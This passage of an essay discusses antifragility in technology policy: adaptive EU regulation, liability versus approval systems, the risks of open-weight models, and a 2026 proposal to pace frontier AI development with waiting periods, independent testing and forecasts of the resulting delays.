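The people who run AI companies already have skin in the game when the risk is human extinction, since they would die too. This does not necessarily make them stop. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. A chief executive who expects a rival to build the same dangerous system next month gains little safety by holding back, however much the executive stands to lose.

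### Calling a policy antifragile after it succeeds

Suppose ten countries loosen their rules on a new technology and two of them prosper. A writer who studies only those two can call their policy antifragile and overlook the eight countries where the same policy failed. Shermer made a similar complaint about Taleb's examples of companies. The temptation to select only successes is greater in government, because officials like to claim that they planned them.

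*Collaborative innovation blocs and antifragility* (Elert and Henrekson, 2020) studies the groups of entrepreneurs, inventors, financiers, skilled employees and customers who together turn an idea into a business. It develops rules of thumb for judging how well such a group would cope with adversity, which is more useful than just labelling the group antifragile. It then uses Sweden's economic history since the 1970s to identify areas where reform could help.

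Rules of thumb are more useful than praise after the event because they can turn out to be wrong. But Elert and Henrekson already knew how Sweden's economy had developed, and studying one country cannot separate the effect of its institutions from the effects of other changes. For instance, Sweden let the krona float in November 1992, and its fall made Swedish exports cheaper. A stronger test would score a dozen countries now and compare the scores with how their new businesses fare in the next recession.

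Taleb replied to Shermer that measuring fragility requires no record of past shocks. This works for a bank whose losses a model can calculate. Nobody has such a model of how a country's capacity to innovate responds to shocks, so advocates of antifragile policy need to commit to predictions instead. For example, before a city allows delivery robots on its pavements, it could publish the conditions it will test, the largest loss it will accept and the result that would end the trial.

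### Feedback that arrives too late

The city can stop its trial only if it hears about the accidents. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Slow responses matter most when harm grows quickly. A harm that doubles every month grows eightfold between quarterly reviews and about 4,000-fold between annual ones.

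*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025) uses 14 criteria to assess how well eight European Union laws on digital technology can respond to new evidence. The EU adopted the laws, which include the AI Act, between 2022 and 2024. Schrepel found that they provide for collecting information but rarely require anyone to act on it. About three-quarters require some data collection on their effects, but only the Digital Services Act requires real-time monitoring, and only for very large platforms. Six contain phrases such as "where appropriate" that make reviews optional in practice. Only the European Commission can start a revision under any of the eight, which Schrepel calls a single point of failure.

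Schrepel proposes four changes:

- keep basic principles in the main law, and put technical thresholds in secondary rules that officials can change quickly;
- monitor AI systems continuously, using reports that computers can read;
- let national authorities, technical bodies and civil society trigger a review once a stated threshold is crossed;
- coordinate what regulators learn under different laws.

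These changes would shorten the delay between a harm and a response. But Schrepel analysed the texts of laws, not their results, so the study does not show that more adaptable laws work better. Schrepel also overstates the AI Act's rigidity by writing that the Commission can add uses to the Act's high-risk list but not remove them. Article 7(3) allows removal under certain conditions. Giving more groups the power to trigger a review would also give companies more chances to weaken a rule they dislike.

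Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser likewise want regulators to keep learning and revising. They argue that a government can change a rule that turns out badly, so it doesn't have to choose between acting now on poor information and waiting until it is too late. In the early days of steam trains, they write, authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the greater danger of exploding boilers. A government that had started with a rule about oxygen could have replaced it with one about boilers.

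In practice, governments often leave rules unchanged. Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey that found 68 per cent of US federal regulations had never been updated. Rules may also change for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser report that the European Commission announced a revision of the AI Act before the Act had fully come into force, and that commentators attributed the revision to pressure from the Trump administration.

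Adaptive regulation suits recurring harms that people can repair, such as those caused by biased hiring software. It protects much less against a harm that is irreversible the first time it happens. A limit on such a harm has to exist beforehand, like the invoice agent's loss cap, and regulators can then adjust it as they learn.

### The costs of holding back

Stolyarov's broadest complaint is that Taleb undervalues technological progress. *Antifragile* warns at length about iatrogenics, meaning harm done by medical treatment, but Stolyarov finds its evidence mostly anecdotal and old, including the death of George Washington in 1799 and a study of children from 1930. He argues that Taleb ignores medicine's success against diseases such as smallpox and polio, and the improvements in farming that saved huge numbers of people from starvation. Someone who counts only the harm interventions cause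 will reject too many of them.

Taleb accepts drastic intervention for the gravely ill, such as a dying cancer patient, but would leave minor ailments alone. Stolyarov objects that a small skin lesion may be the start of a deadly cancer. To follow Taleb's rule, a patient first needs a diagnosis, which depends on the systematic medical science that Taleb often treats with suspicion.

Opponents of regulation and people who want more of it can both appeal to the harms of inaction. Thierer argues that people overlook the useful products that never appear because rules prevent companies from learning by experiment. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser are concerned with the neglected damage that accumulates while a government waits, and they compare waiting to letting pollution run its course before starting to clean up.

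In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson argues that governments can usually avoid passing new laws without leaving people unprotected, because general laws already cover fraud, injury and broken contracts whatever technology is involved. He also argues that legislators cannot learn enough to write good rules for a fast-changing field, that well-organised companies tend to shape the resulting rules, and that agencies then find those rules too cumbersome to update. He cites a Mississippi law requiring social media platforms to verify users' ages as an example of rules that favour large firms. The small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply.

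Courts develop general law case by case, so a bad ruling usually does limited damage and later judges can correct it. This makes Dickinson's proposal a form of decentralised trial and error. The proposal also has the weaknesses of liability, since a court acts only after someone has suffered harm, identified who caused it and brought a case.

Many of Dickinson's historical examples of overreaction, such as the alarm over comic books and video games, concern things that did little damage. The sedative thalidomide, by contrast, caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 children worldwide. Very few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, had refused in 1960 to approve the drug without more evidence. Lawsuits could compensate families in other countries but could not undo the injuries. One success doesn't justify every approval system,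 since the same kind of caution can delay a drug that would save lives. But the case shows that general law is a poor substitute for advance testing when the harm is severe and permanent.

### Open weights and concentrated control

Taleb prefers decentralised systems because a mistake in one part stays local. That reasoning fails when a dangerous capability is spread widely, since one failure anywhere is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose five companies each control a powerful AI model, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of allowing a catastrophic misuse. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.5 per cent a year. If the model's weights are public and 10,000 groups run their own copies, each with a 0.01 per cent chance a year, the total rises to 63 per cent, even though each group is ten times safer than a company.

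For other harms, distributing model weights widely reduces the risk. A company with its own copy of a model could keep its agents running through an interruption like the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Outside researchers can study an open model closely, and its users do not depend on one supplier's prices or politics. Concentrated control also gives a few executives or officials a great deal of power, and everyone suffers if they abuse it.

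Open weights let many people run and alter a model, but its design remains centralised, so a thousand companies that adapt the same model may all inherit its faults. Cloudflare could repair every copy at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people install it, and an attacker can keep the old one.

This dispute has divided the industry. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, reports that Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, have disagreed about China and open-source AI all year. A general argument for or against decentralisation cannot settle the dispute, because the answer differs between models. A model that helps a small company sort invoices poses little danger whoever has its weights, but no later lawsuit or patch could remove the danger of releasing weights that would help someone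 create a pandemic.

Developers have a reason to test a model before releasing its weights, because they cannot take the weights back afterwards. Waiting six months, for example, keeps open the option to publish later, but it also prolongs concentrated control. The option is worth little if an equally capable model is already public.

### The 2026 proposal to pace AI

The dispute over how fast to develop AI raises nearly all these objections. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that companies should slow the improvement of AI models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model (one of the most capable) and submit it to testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations. Independent evaluators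 would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. The government could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable.

Amodei also proposed a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. He wants to prevent each model from building its successor without human understanding. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

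In Taleb's terms, a waiting period creates an option to stop. Suppose one new model in 50 would cause $50 billion of harm if a company deployed it immediately, and 60 days of testing would identify half of those models. The expected saving from blocking them is 0.02 × 0.5 × $50 billion, or $500 million per new model. If nobody had the power to act on the test results, the saving would be zero. Outside testing and the power to block deployment are therefore as important as the length of the wait.

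The wait itself would delay progress by less than its full length, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose a company's researchers make 2 units of progress a month with the old model and would make 2.5 with the new one. A two-month wait leaves them 1 unit behind, which is 0.4 months, or 12 days, of work with the new model.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled the effects in more detail. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median estimates for two milestones, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

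| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. The company's other research continued during the delay. All these figures come from versions of one group's model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain. They also measure only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, not the value of any safety work done in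 the extra time.

Even so, the estimates are far from the extra "year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day commitment to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one, and would prefer to pause AI research and negotiate an international slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Häggström and Lifland judge the proposal against a pause, while Amodei judges it against a race that others would continue.

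David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, attacks the plan from the other side. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. He argues that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of compliance but the makers of many small custom models cannot. Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. A $5 million audit would take half the revenue of a company with $10 million, but only 0.01% of the revenue of one with $50 billion.

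The strength of the charge depends on which models the law covers. Amodei's proposals concern frontier models, so they should not apply to a firm that adapts a small model to handle its own invoices. The burden of the waiting period also varies by company, and is greatest for those whose newest models speed up their research most. But a threshold based on computing power could cover smaller firms as computing gets cheaper, and large companies would have the most influence over any revision. According to VandeHei and Allen, AI safety advocates add that small models can also be dangerous when people can download and modify them. Exempting every small model would answer Sacks's objection but would not address that danger.

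*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wants product liability, not an approval system, to discipline AI companies, and that strict European liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026. Those rules let individuals claim for injuries and some other losses from defective software without proving negligence. A business such as Hugging Face cannot claim under them, and they do not cover free software supplied outside a commercial activity. Liability is also weakest against the small firms Sacks wants to protect, because they have the least money to pay for a disaster.

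Sacks also told the laboratories to slow down on their own. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him saying that fear of AI "is becoming a panic". Amodei partly shares his faith in voluntary action. He describes a "race to the top", in which job candidates tell rival companies that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, and the rivals then take more interest in it. Amodei is describing his own company, and he accepts that competition also discourages such practices. VandeHei and Allen note that the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there had been no new laws or real enforcement.

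Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced the 14-day wait, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Investors may have thought the wait would cost little, expected regulation to favour the company, or reacted to something else, so the rise neither confirms nor refutes the charge of regulatory capture.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares part of Sacks's suspicion but favours regulation. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race, and asks whether the industry should police itself. A law could address this by having a public agency choose the evaluators and by barring evaluators from paid work for the companies they test. The agency would still need people who understand frontier models, and many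 of them work for the laboratories.
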